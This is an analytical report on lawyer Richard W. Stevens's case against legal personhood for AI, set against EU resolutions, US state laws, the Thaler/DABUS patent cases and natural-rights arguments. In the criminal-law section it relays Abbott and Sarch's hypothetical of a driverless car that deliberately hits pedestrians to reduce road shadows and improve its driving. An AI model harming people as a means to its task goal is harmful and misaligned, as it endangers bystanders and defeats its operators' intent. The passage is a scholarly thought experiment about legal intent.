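# Richard W. Stevens's legal arguments against granting AI systems legal personhood

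## Legal personhood for machines and the European proposal of 2017

Legal personhood for artificial intelligence would let a machine hold rights or owe duties in its own name, as a human being or a company can. Richard W. Stevens, an American lawyer, has argued against it since 2021. He believes that machines should have no rights and that the companies that make them should pay for the harm the machines do. Over the same period, legislators in several American states have also considered and rejected legal personhood for AI. The European Parliament had rejected it slightly earlier, for very different reasons.

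Stevens earned degrees in computer science and law in San Diego, according to the biographical note beneath his essay *Why Don't Robots Have Rights?* (Mind Matters, 2022). He litigated civil and administrative cases in California and Washington, D.C., specialised in appellate briefs and in motions that ask a judge to decide a case without a trial, and taught legal research and writing at two law schools. He is a fellow of the Walter Bradley Center on Natural and Artificial Intelligence, part of the Discovery Institute. The institute is a think tank best known for promoting intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of a designer, and Stevens has also written about this at length. In its appeal to readers, the center refers to "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", the doctrine that human beings differ in kind from animals and machines. His institution thus held his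 conclusion before he argued for it, though this does not determine whether his arguments are sound.

Stevens makes his arguments in short articles, often prompted by a news item or someone else's essay, and in podcasts with the engineer Robert J. Marks on Mind Matters, the center's website. He has not set out the case in a treatise that defines its terms, so the definitions that follow come from general legal and philosophical usage.

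### What the law means by a person

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. Lawyers call a human being a natural person, to distinguish people from the companies, cities and other bodies that also count as legal persons. Moral philosophers distinguish between moral agents, whom others can hold responsible for what they do, and moral patients, whom others can wrong. A healthy adult is both. A newborn is only a moral patient, because she can be wronged but nobody blames her for anything.

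Legal personhood is a set of rights and duties that varies from one kind of person to another. A company can own property, make contracts, run up debts, sue, be sued and be convicted of a crime, but it cannot marry or vote. A three-year-old can inherit a house, and a guardian can sue on her behalf if somebody injures her, but she cannot sell the house herself or be convicted of a crime. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a group of independent experts convened by the European Commission, allowed that a machine's legal personality could in theory consist of obligations alone. The question of whether an AI should be a legal person is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which rights and duties it would have.

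The legal philosopher Visa Kurki, in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, distinguishes passive legal personhood, which an infant or a comatose patient has, from active legal personhood, which belongs to those who can make contracts and manage property. On Kurki's account, a machine could be a purely passive legal person only if it had ultimate value, meaning that it mattered for its own sake. A machine without such value could qualify only through what it can do, for example by administering a project that humans had defined.

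Something can be made a legal person for two separate reasons. It may deserve the status, for example because it can suffer or has a dignity that the law ought to respect. Or the status may be useful to other people, which is why companies have it. The European proposal of 2017 was almost wholly about this second reason. An argument against one reason may not apply to the other. Proof that no machine will ever feel anything would answer the claim that machines deserve rights, but it would not show whether a driverless taxi with its own insurance policy and bank account might make a convenient defendant.

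### The resolution of 16 February 2017

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) opens with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague, but its main legal subject is compensation. The members reasoned that robots had begun to learn from experience and to take "quasi-independent decisions". Fault-based rules apply only when a human could have foreseen and avoided the harm. The EU product liability directive then in force required an injured person to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them. A robot that keeps learning after it leaves the factory might injure someone even though it had no manufacturing defect and nobody could have predicted what it did. The members concluded that the traditional rules would not identify who had to pay in such a case. They saw a similar gap in contract law for machines that choose their own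 trading partners and negotiate terms.

Parliament defined autonomy as the ability to make decisions and carry them out without outside control, and called it "purely technological", so the proposal did not depend on a robot having an inner life. Its list of a smart robot's characteristics includes the absence of biological life and "at least a minor physical support". The members therefore had embodied machines in mind, and a chatbot fits their description badly.

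Parliament then asked the Commission, the EU's executive, to propose legislation and to study "all possible legal solutions" while assessing its effects. Paragraph 59 lists six, under letters:

- (a) compulsory insurance for some categories of robot, which producers or owners would take out, as car owners do;
- (b) a compensation fund, which would cover uninsured damage but serve other purposes as well;
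- (c) limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into such a fund or jointly take out insurance;
- (d) a choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot;
- (e) a public register linking each robot to its fund by an individual number;
- (f) "in the long run", a specific legal status for robots.

Under paragraph 59(f), the last item in a list, "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament added that the status might apply wherever robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties. It described the status no further, giving electronic persons a duty but no stated rights. To pay damages, a robot would presumably have needed some power to own property, but Parliament did not address this.

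The European proposal of 2017 sought no immediate change in who is responsible for a robot. Paragraph 56 states that, at the present stage, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". The proposal also called for a trainer's share of responsibility to grow with the length of the robot's training. Mady Delvaux, who steered the text through Parliament, said its purpose was never to give robots human rights but to ensure that a robot remained "a machine with a human backing it" (quoted in Amoiridis, *The timeline of e-personhood*).

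Item (c) was arguably a greater risk to accident victims than electronic personhood, because it would let companies cap what they owe without creating an electronic person. It is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 52, in which Parliament insisted that victims should not recover less merely because a non-human agent caused the damage.

Members passed the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary of *Civil law rules on robotics*. It was a request and created no law, so Zevenbergen and co-authors (2018) called it a "non-legislative resolution". They proposed five conditions for AI personhood (technological, economic, legal, moral and social) and judged that AI personhood met none of them and was unlikely to do so soon.

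### The open letter of 2018

Paragraph 59(f) was only a request, but it provoked a campaign. In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter urging the Commission not to create electronic persons. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) reported in mid-April that more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics had signed the letter and that they found the plan "nonsensical and non-pragmatic". By 8 June it had 257 signatories, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a RENFORCE Blog post by a participant in a Utrecht seminar who had decided to sign.

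The signatories first rejected Parliament's premise that liability for a self-learning robot would be impossible to prove. They traced this belief to science fiction and to "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", as Gizmodo quoted them. In the letter, printed in full in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, they then rejected three existing models of legal status. If robots had the status of natural persons, they argued, robots would acquire human rights such as dignity and citizenship, in conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. They argued that the company model fails because a company has human beings who represent and direct it, and a robot does not. They also rejected the trust, in which one party manages property for another's benefit, because it is complicated, would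 not settle liability and still needs a human trustee.

The human-rights objection does not address what Parliament proposed. Paragraph 59(f) contains a duty to pay for damage, and companies have had that duty for centuries without gaining a right to dignity. The objection to the company model is stronger, but there is a reply to it. Robots have owners and makers, and Delvaux assumed that one of them is behind the machine. But if a human or a company is behind it, an injured person can usually sue that party directly, so it is hard to see what the electronic person is for.

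At the Utrecht seminar, two speakers argued that human involvement in a robot's actions could still be traced, and Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU had the power to confer legal personality on robots. The post criticised Parliament's definition of autonomy as too loose. It suggested that, by that standard, even the Game of Life, a computer simulation in which cells on a grid switch on and off under a few fixed rules, could be said to take decisions.

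### How the European institutions let the idea go

In November 2019, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies concluded that it was unnecessary to give autonomous systems legal personality for purposes of liability. The experts wrote that harm from even a fully autonomous machine generally results from a risk that some existing person or company ought to bear, and that where it does not, new laws aimed at individuals are better than a new category of legal person. For the last point, they cited a paper on punishing AI by Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch. Stevens attacked the ideas of Abbott, a law professor, two years later.

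They argued mainly that an electronic person would need its own funds, because a defendant without assets cannot compensate an injured person. If the law made a driverless car liable for its accidents in place of its operator, somebody would have to pay the car's insurance premiums or endow it with assets. If that money fell short, victims would pursue whoever profits from the car, much as creditors sometimes persuade a court to hold a company's owners liable for its debts. The experts called this "piercing the electronic veil". The car's personhood would be a formality if the money was enough to match what victims already receive.

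This is a strong argument against using electronic personhood to assign liability. Electronic personhood would give the victim a single, obvious defendant, but the register in item (e) and compulsory insurance would do much the same without making the car a person. The experts did not address whether a machine might deserve legal status, beyond remarking that any such status would raise ethical issues. They also took no position on company law, such as whether an AI could sit on a board.

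The European Parliament changed course on 20 October 2020. Its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) stated that it was "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems", because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. The draft regulation attached to the resolution was to start by clarifying that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to its summary of the text.

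Contrary to the open letter, the members still believed that it could be very difficult, or even impossible, to trace a particular harm to a particular human decision. That concern had led them to suggest a new kind of legal person in 2017. In 2020 they instead proposed making everyone who creates, maintains or controls the risk liable, whether or not anyone can reconstruct what went wrong inside the machine. Some scholars, including Papakonstantinou and de Hert in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, thought this was a mistake.

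Stevens seems to have taken no part in the European debate. His 2022 essay on robot rights does not mention the resolution, none of his recent articles at Mind Matters has a title that concerns it, and no other piece by him on the subject has turned up. Denyse O'Leary's *Can machines be persons?*, which the site ran in 2018, discussed the proposal and warned that people drawn to a grand legal scheme may see things in AI that are not there. Any comparison between Stevens's arguments and Parliament's is therefore this report's own.

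### AI systems in the law today

The law ordinarily treats an AI system as a thing, and a claim about what it did goes to a person or company that owns, sells or runs it. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had granted citizenship to a humanoid robot named Sophia, but such gestures have not changed the general rule.

Several American states have barred AI personhood by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, and *Idaho Legislation* reproduces the section, under which artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". The next sentence preserves the status of corporations, municipalities and other entities that Idaho already recognised. Idaho's legislators thus kept personhood for companies, the standard case of a person made for convenience, but denied it to machines whatever the reason offered for granting it. North Dakota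 followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

By June 2026, at least nine state legislatures had introduced or enacted measures denying AI legal personhood, according to Tony Rost in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House had passed its bill 94 to 2. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, thought AI should have no "more rights than a hammer", as Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reported. In April 2026, both chambers in Tennessee passed a bill that excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) listed the bill as awaiting the governor's signature, and Rost still listed it as pending in June. A Missouri bill would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes of state law and bar them from being anyone's spouse, according to the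 summary in the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746*. In September 2026, Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, proposed that AI can be neither a person nor a shield against criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

The sponsors' motives vary. The Washington State bill came after voters in one city had given a river legal rights, and its sponsor listed AI among the things to be excluded from personhood, along with the weather. The Ohio sponsor, Claggett, holds views much closer to Stevens's. He argues that human beings are made in the image of God and machines are not, and he wants courts to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", as News From The States reported.

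Rost objects that these laws settle the question permanently, since none expires or provides for scientific review. He would add a ten-year limit, or a duty to reconsider if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed. Any later legislature can repeal the laws, so they are not permanent, but he is right that nothing requires anyone to reconsider them. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June 2026.

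A law like Idaho's that only prohibits legal personhood for AI also does less to assign blame than supporters of such laws tend to suggest. It prevents lawsuits against AI systems, which nobody could have sued anyway, and leaves courts to decide whether the maker, the seller or the user has to pay.

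## 2021 and 2022: whether a machine can be a criminal, an inventor or a taxpayer

Stevens published his first three articles on the legal status of machines in Mind Matters in June and July 2021. He was replying to Ryan Abbott, a physician and lawyer who teaches law at the University of Surrey. Abbott's interview with IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, was titled "Can a Robot Be Arrested? Hold a Patent? Pay Income Taxes?" Stevens devoted one article to each question.

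In *The Reasonable Robot*, Abbott proposes a principle of AI legal neutrality, under which "the law should not discriminate between AI and human behavior". He means that when a machine and a person do the same job, the law should not favor either without a good reason. At present a company might replace a good worker with a worse machine to save tax, or avoid a useful machine because it fears losing the rights to what the machine invents. Abbott treats neutrality as a default that lawmakers may set aside for safety, transparency or accountability.

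Abbott argues for legal neutrality between human and AI behaviour, but he does not treat AI as the equal of people. He writes that AI does not morally deserve rights because it lacks humanlike consciousness and interests, and that his book "does not advocate for AI's having rights or legal personhood". He allows one exception, when treating a machine as a holder of rights would benefit people, and gives the example of a driverless car that needs to hold its own insurance policy. This is close to what the European Parliament had in mind in 2017.

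In a 2022 Mind Matters podcast, *Defining the Role of AI in Patents*, Stevens correctly told Robert J. Marks that Abbott does not argue for AI personhood. Stevens and Abbott therefore agree that machines deserve no rights. They disagree about what the law should do when a machine kills someone, invents something or takes over a job. Only the dispute about crime bears directly on whether a machine should be a legal person.

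### Crime and the guilty mind

To convict someone of most crimes, a prosecutor has to prove a guilty act and a guilty mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*. The act must be voluntary. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, excludes reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep. The guilty mind may be intent, knowledge that a result is practically certain, or recklessness, which means knowingly taking a substantial risk. If a driver hits and kills a pedestrian, it is murder if the driver aimed at the pedestrian but not if the driver was having a seizure.

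These rules support an argument from moral agency. Blame is appropriate only for a being that can weigh reasons and act on them. A machine has no mind to do this with, so it cannot be guilty of anything. *The Adventures of Picciotto Roboto*, a paper on AI and criminal law, presents this as the standard legal view and treats consciousness as necessary for both legal and moral agency.

Stevens's conclusion is much the same. *Can a Robot be Arrested and Prosecuted?*, the earliest of the three articles at Mind Matters, begins by defining an arrest as the forcible but lawful detention of a person. He concedes that anyone can forcibly detain a robot, as science fiction films often show. The difficulty he raised in the podcast was punishment: "You're not going to jail the computer." He recalled that English courts once punished animals and objects that had caused harm, and he thought it would make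 little sense to imprison AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. He describes software as "human thinking put into a symbolic form", and on that view any guilty mind behind a machine's crime belongs to a human being.

An Uber driver who ran somebody over would be liable, but a driverless taxi has no driver to hold responsible. Stevens's answer, according to a note beneath Mind Matters' *Should Robots Pay Taxes?*, is a legal culture that holds people accountable for AI code "designed to steal, cause damage, or even kill". That would cover a programmer who writes code to kill, but it helps less when a taxi's makers meant it to drive safely and made a mistake.

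An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona, in a case close to Stevens's hypothetical one. According to The Next Web (2019), the car's software did not correctly classify her as a pedestrian, and the car depended on its human operator to brake. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was allegedly watching a television show on her phone. The county attorney's office that examined the case did not find Uber liable and did not explain why, but prosecutors charged Vasquez. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies autonomous vehicles, worried that this would suggest the companies had no responsibility. He said in Stanford CIS's *Uber self-driving car operator charged in pedestrian death* that Uber's testing programme had made the lapse "foreseeable and almost inevitable".

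The hard part of the Arizona case was dividing the blame between a distracted operator and the company that ran the test. Nobody had to decide whether the car was a moral agent, and the argument that machines cannot be guilty does not help divide the blame. Prosecutors there charged the person at the wheel, but a driverless taxi has no such person. Ryan Calo, another law professor, wrote in Stanford CIS's *Four Questions* that the law will struggle when a robot causes a truly unexpected harm, because courts look for intent in criminal cases.

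Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, try to fill this gap. They begin with Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that spent $100 in bitcoin a week on an online marketplace and had its purchases sent to a Swiss gallery. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized it, then returned everything except the Ecstasy. The program had known creators, so Abbott and Sarch imagine harder cases. Volunteers around the world might have written it together, or it might have been meant to buy supplies for student rooms and learned to buy drugs in a way its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. They call it a Hard AI Crime when a machine does what would be criminal in a person and no identifiable human is criminally to blame.

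Abbott and Sarch then look for ways to convict the machine. Courts already attribute an employee's guilty mind to her company, and they could attribute a developer's guilty mind to his AI in the same way. But in a Hard AI Crime there may be no guilty developer. Legislators could create machine offences that require no guilty mind, though they would also have to deal with the rule that a crime needs a voluntary act. More speculatively, courts could infer an AI's purpose from its behaviour. On this test, a car intends to hit a pedestrian if it looks for ways to make the collision more likely and steers accordingly. Abbott and Sarch imagine a car that hits pedestrians to reduce the shadows on the road, because fewer shadows improve its driving. They suspect that this would count as intentional, since the car would be using the collision as a means to its goal.

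None of this requires the car to feel anything. Abbott and Sarch define legal guilt as acting in a way that shows too little regard for interests the law protects. Companies can meet that definition without being conscious, and courts convict them. This is a serious answer to the argument from moral agency, and Stevens's remark about jailing computers does not rebut it, because nobody can jail a company either.

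But a company consists of people, who can respond to the threat of prosecution. Abbott and Sarch accept that AI as currently designed probably will not. Punishing AI would deter only owners and developers who feared losing a valuable system, and a court can threaten those people directly. Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI "is not justified". It would require radical changes to the law and might encourage the belief that AI has rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

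That is close to what Stevens wants, but he differs from Abbott and Sarch on principle. A convicted machine would be a legal person in a limited sense, with its own duty to obey the criminal law. Stevens thinks this idea makes no sense, while Abbott and Sarch think it is coherent but its drawbacks are too great, so they could change their minds if the alternatives failed. A few philosophers go further. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, argues that future military robots could be blameworthy for war crimes even though they would be unable to feel pain.

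### Inventing something and owning the patent

The phrase "hold a patent" conflates two legal roles, inventor and owner. The inventor is the human who conceived the invention. The owner is whoever has the rights to it, usually a company, because employees commonly sign their rights over to their employers. Stevens confused these roles in Mind Matters' *Can a Robot Hold a Patent?*, where he wrote that a corporation cannot be granted a patent. He corrected this in a later podcast, Mind Matters' *Can Artificial Intelligence Hold Copyright or Patents?*, explaining that an application must name the human inventor, although the company may own the patent.

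Abbott wants patent offices to name an AI as the inventor when it has done what would make a human the inventor. The AI's owner would own the patent, just as the owner of a bread machine owns the loaf it bakes, and the AI itself would own nothing. His reason is that patents can motivate the people who build and use an AI, though not the AI itself, and those people may lose protection if no human qualifies as the inventor. Siemens reported in 2019 that it had been unable to file for protection on several AI-generated inventions for this reason.

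Stevens accepts Abbott's rule about ownership and praises it as consistent with the Western tradition of property, but he denies that a machine ever invents anything. Humans design the hardware, write the software, set the task, supply the data and define success, so "the first cause is still the human". Stevens told Marks that if a man uses a drill and a jigsaw to build something for his house, the man made it, not the tools.

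This is true of where AI systems come from, but it does not establish who invented a particular thing. In US patent law, conception means forming a definite and complete idea of an invention that would work in practice. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody, explained that a person who only specifies the result he wants has not conceived the invention. An engineer who builds a system for designing antibodies may never have thought of the antibody it produces. Humans can therefore be the first cause of an invention that no human conceived, and Abbott is worried about such inventions.

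Marks tried to rule out machine creativity another way. He described a simulation in which hunted creatures unexpectedly began to sacrifice themselves one at a time while the others hid in a corner. He did not count this as creative, because he could explain it afterwards from the code. Stevens replied that one can explain any algorithm's behavior this way. If Stevens is right, no software can pass Marks's test for creativity, whatever the software produces.

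Stephen Thaler, the president of Imagination Engines, took the issue to court, with Abbott as his lawyer. Thaler filed two US patent applications that named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor. The patent office refused them because "a machine does not qualify as an inventor", according to Justia's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). On 5 August 2022 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, agreed that the Patent Act requires an inventor to be a natural person. The judges declined to "ponder these metaphysical matters" about invention and the rights of AI, and left open whether people can patent what they invent with AI's help. Abbott called the decision "narrow and textualist" and said it made AI-generated inventions unpatentable in the United States, according to Slashdot's *Inventors Must Be Human, Federal Circuit Rules*.

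Stevens welcomed the ruling in his Mind Matters article *US Federal court rules* (2022). He wrote that a man gets the credit for digging a hole, not his shovel, and that Thaler could have named himself as the inventor and perhaps received both patents. That advice is doubtful, because Thaler maintained that DABUS had conceived both inventions by itself, so he could hardly have declared that he had. Stevens also observed that DABUS could not apply for a patent or sign one over to Thaler. This was a fair point about DABUS, but a current AI agent could draft both the application and the assignment.

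American law in 2026 is closer to Stevens's view than to Abbott's, though the courts have not adopted Stevens's reasoning. The patent office's November 2025 guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. The guidance does not bind judges, who have yet to rule on that approach. 商傳媒 reported that a single claim without a human inventor might invalidate a whole patent. PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026) reports that AI agents are producing inventions faster than patent offices can define who owns them.

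Thaler also failed to win copyright for a picture that he said an earlier system, the Creativity Machine, had made by itself. A federal district court ruled against him in 2023 because copyright requires human creativity, according to AEI's *Another Courtroom Loss for AI Creations as Automatoners Prevail Again*. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear the case, according to AI Law Wiki's *Thaler v Vidal*. When Marks asked whether the Copyright Office could enforce its ban on AI-generated art, Stevens's practical advice was "don't tell them". Abbott suspects that people have been getting patents on AI-generated inventions for decades by not disclosing the AI's role.

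The patent dispute has little to do with legal personhood. A company is a legal person and still cannot be an inventor, so DABUS would have lost even if Congress had given it the same status as a company. Stevens nevertheless sees a larger campaign behind the litigation. He told Marks that if a court credited a machine with inventing, activists could cite the ruling in other cases and in arguments for new laws, and the public might come to believe that computers are conscious. He admitted that he had not interviewed Thaler, but his suspicion has some basis, since Imagination Engines advertises DABUS as developing "subjective feelings". Abbott's argument for naming the machine as the inventor does not depend on it having such feelings.

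The Mind Matters summary of the longer podcast uses the tool argument to draw a broader conclusion, that AI should not receive legal personhood because humans create and control it. That does not follow, because humans also create and control companies, which are legal persons. The tool argument is a good reply to someone who thinks DABUS deserves a patent, but not to someone who wants machines to be legal persons for convenience.

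### Taxes on automation

Abbott complains that American tax law rewards businesses for replacing people even when the machine is no better. Employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on software, so a chatbot that costs as much as a shop assistant before tax costs less after tax. By his figures, income and employment taxes supply almost 90% of federal revenue, and mass automation could erode both. He considers abolishing payroll taxes or taxing AI directly, though he fears a tax on AI would penalise innovation. He prefers raising taxes on corporate profits and capital gains.

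In *Should Robots Pay Taxes?*, Stevens called this "the scariest question yet". Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argued that officials can never know enough about millions of separate decisions to predict what a tax will do, and that politicians would favour some industries over others. These objections apply to almost any tax, including the payroll taxes that already make workers more expensive than machines, so they do not show that the current system is better than Abbott's.

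Neither man's position depends on whether a machine is a person. Businesses and investors would pay the taxes Abbott proposes, much as a landlord pays the property tax on a building. A robot could owe tax itself only if it could own money, which Abbott does not suggest.

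## November 2022: the natural-rights argument against robot rights

Stevens and Abbott had agreed that machines deserve no rights, so neither had needed to argue the point at length. Stevens did so in November 2022, in reply to Jonny Thomson, a writer for the website Big Think. Thomson had just asked why robots have no rights, and worried that later generations would "look back aghast" at how people treated robots. In *Why Don't Robots Have Rights? A Lawyer's Response*, published on Mind Matters, Stevens argued from natural rights, which a being has because of what it is, whether or not any law grants them.

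### Thomson's scale and Stevens's objection

Thomson borrowed his method from debates about animals, where sentience (the ability to feel) and sapience (complex intelligence) matter. Nobody can observe an animal's feelings directly, but Thomson thinks people should assume that it has them. The more sentience and sapience an animal seems to have, on a scale from amoebas to primates, the stronger its claim to care and respect. Thomson would put robots on the same scale. He admits that a machine can imitate emotion, but replies that animal emotion is probably also electrochemical, or a kind of software.

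Stevens complains that Thomson never defines a right and skips the question of whether a robot could be a person. He also considers it speculative that engineers will ever build robots with general intelligence or feelings. For the sake of argument, though, he supposes that in 50 years robots will be generally intelligent and behave so convincingly that people judge them at least as sentient as other mammals. His main objection therefore does not depend on the limits of 2022 technology.

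Stevens objects that people would have to judge each being's intelligence and sentience. Somebody would have to choose the intelligence tests and decide how much each result counts. He considers the SAT, the American college entrance exam, objective only in that it applies the same statistically derived criteria to every candidate. A robot programmed to excel at the SAT might be less intelligent than a person who does badly on it. He thinks sentience is "totally subjective" because observers can only infer it from what a robot says and does. He concludes that on Thomson's scale, a being's rights would depend on what others thought of it.

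### Whether a test is subjective because people apply it

Stevens confuses sentience with people's estimates of it. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed that babies that young hardly felt pain. The babies' pain did not depend on the doctors' opinion. Sentience can likewise be objective even if everyone who tries to detect it is guessing. The example also partly supports Stevens, since it shows how badly people can misjudge a being that cannot speak for itself.

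His argument about intelligence is stronger. There may be no fact about how much musical ability should count relative to arithmetical ability, so any single ranking of intelligence reflects somebody's preferences. But a defender of robot rights does not need a ranking. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* considers only machines with humanlike reasoning and a humanlike capacity for joy and suffering. Many writers on animal ethics disregard intelligence altogether, because a being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, however unintelligent it is.

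In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the American law professor Lawrence Solum imagined a court case in which an AI sues for its freedom under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, and testifies that it is conscious. Its owner's lawyer calls it a zombie that only acts as if it were aware. The AI's lawyer answers that nobody can directly observe another person's consciousness either. Solum thought a jury could decide for either side and that the jurors' everyday dealings with AIs would influence them. He presumed that machines are not conscious, because as far as anyone knows only brains have ever produced consciousness. Behaviour previously seen only in conscious beings would count as evidence against that presumption.

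Language models have weakened this kind of evidence. Developers train them on vast amounts of writing in which people describe their feelings, so a model can produce a moving account of pain whether or not it feels any. Stevens is right to distrust the impression such accounts make, but their unreliability shows only that sentience is hard to detect.

The Sentience Institute (2022) interviewed David Gunkel, who wrote *Robot Rights*, a month after Stevens's essay appeared. Gunkel distrusts such tests as much as Stevens does. He argues that philosophers cannot agree on what consciousness is or detect it from outside, so he would look at how people encounter and respond to a robot instead of asking what it has inside it. He also points out that not all rights are human rights, so a robot might have one right without having the rest. Stevens's objection works better against Gunkel than against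 Thomson, because if moral status comes from relationships, a being's rights depend on how others regard it. A company could then manufacture the relationship by designing a lovable robot.

### Locke, the Declaration and the Bible

Stevens contrasts Thomson's scale with what he calls an objective framework. He quotes the philosopher John Locke, who held that reason teaches people, "being all equal and independent", not to harm one another in life, health, liberty or possessions. He then cites the Declaration of Independence, which names a Creator as the source of these rights, and the biblical teaching that God made human beings in his image. In this framework, people have rights simply because they are human. They have a right to life because God specially created human beings, to liberty because human life needs it to thrive and love, and to property because it lets people prosper.

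Locke's definition of a person complicates the natural-rights argument against robot rights. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he distinguished a man from a person, and defined a person as a thinking, intelligent being with reason and reflection that can consider itself as itself. This definition depends on capacities that a machine might in principle have.

Stevens's own framework also relies on human judgement. He writes that robots lack God's concern "as best we can surmise", and this estimate is harder to check than an estimate of pain.

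Solum discussed almost the same religious argument in a footnote and concluded that it "could not prevail in our pluralist society". He believed officials must justify their decisions on grounds that citizens of any faith could accept as reasonable. He noted that another law professor, Kent Greenawalt, disagreed and would let people rely on religious reasons when shared reasons cannot settle a question of moral status. Robot rights may well raise such a question. If Greenawalt is right, Stevens can fairly bring his faith to the debate, but he still gives readers who do not share it little reason to accept his conclusion.

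Personhood can be limited to humans on secular grounds. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, John Ehrett (2026) quotes the law professor Richard Cupp, who bases personhood on belonging to the human community. Moral agency is the norm in that community, so a newborn qualifies although she is not yet a moral agent. Cupp was writing about lawsuits seeking the release of two captive chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko. A New York appeals court rejected their claim because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties.

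Cupp's principle explains why an infant has rights and a chimpanzee does not, but it may not always exclude machines. If engineers built a kind of robot for which moral agency was normal, the only reason left to exclude it would be that it isn't biological. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, quoted in *The Legal Rights of Robots*, thought that discriminating by the "softness or hardness of the body parts" was as silly as discriminating by skin colour. Solum shared this intuition but admitted that he had no answer for someone who holds that being human is itself the deepest reason for protecting people.

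### Three reasons why robots have no natural rights

Stevens's first reason is that robots are not human and that nothing people make artificially is equivalent to a human. This largely repeats his premise. It also proves less than he needs, because dogs are not human either, and Stevens thinks people owe animals respect and care.

His second reason, meant to distinguish robots from dogs, is that God created animals and told people to look after them, but did not create robots. Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, had already answered this argument. Solum summarises his answer as saying that an omnipotent God can give an AI a soul. Stevens does not explain why God would not do so. His argument also does not show that makers owe nothing to what they make. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* opens with Frankenstein's monster telling his creator that the monster is owed justice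 more than any other being.

The third reason is that robots have no abilities "outside of whatever the designers imagine", and that they have no interest in life, liberty or property and only imitate having one.

The claim about abilities is now hard to defend. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October, with a formal version for the proof-checking program Lean. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate solutions is intractably hard. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. The system's designers can hardly have imagined a construction that was new to her. Even Ehrett, who opposes rights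 for AI, concedes that engineers often cannot explain why their systems reach the results they do. Stevens could reply that the designers had at least imagined a machine that proves theorems, but this would save the claim only by making it too weak to bear on rights.

Such results do not affect the claim about interests, because a system can prove a theorem without caring whether it is true, and without minding if somebody switches it off afterwards. Solum made the same point when he asked whether an AI "could experience its life as a good to itself". If it could not, he saw no reason to give it constitutional rights for its own sake. The claim about interests is the strongest part of Stevens's essay, and it does not require belief in God.

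But Stevens mostly asserts, rather than argues, that a robot's interests are imitations, which assumes the answer to the question in dispute. The claim is also hard to reconcile with his earlier concession that people might one day judge robots to be sentient. If that judgement were correct, the robots would have a real interest in avoiding pain, whoever had built them. Solum asked why transistors could not produce consciousness if neurons can, but allowed that perhaps only neurons do. Stevens needs it to be true that only neurons do, and he offers no evidence for it.

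### Whether robot rights would endanger disabled people

Stevens ends by warning that if robots earn rights by seeming clever and emotional enough, people will come to judge human beings the same way. Those in power could then decide that some peaceful people deserve fewer rights, he argues, and rights would be reduced to "acceptability" and "permissions".

Ehrett develops this argument. He fears that basing personhood on intelligence would make it a matter of degree, which would increase the pressure to abort foetuses likely to have intellectual disabilities and to practise euthanasia on people in mental decline. He argues that people learn what to value from the law, so if a statute granted machines personhood for their cognition, people would learn to see less intelligent humans as worth less.

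Basing rights on being human has an advantage, because nobody has to pass a test. It protects permanently unconscious patients, whom a test of sentience might exclude. A test of sentience would protect nearly everyone else with an intellectual disability equally well, since people with severe intellectual disabilities can suffer. The risk of excluding people comes mainly from a test of sapience, which Thomson included but other defenders of robot rights can leave out.

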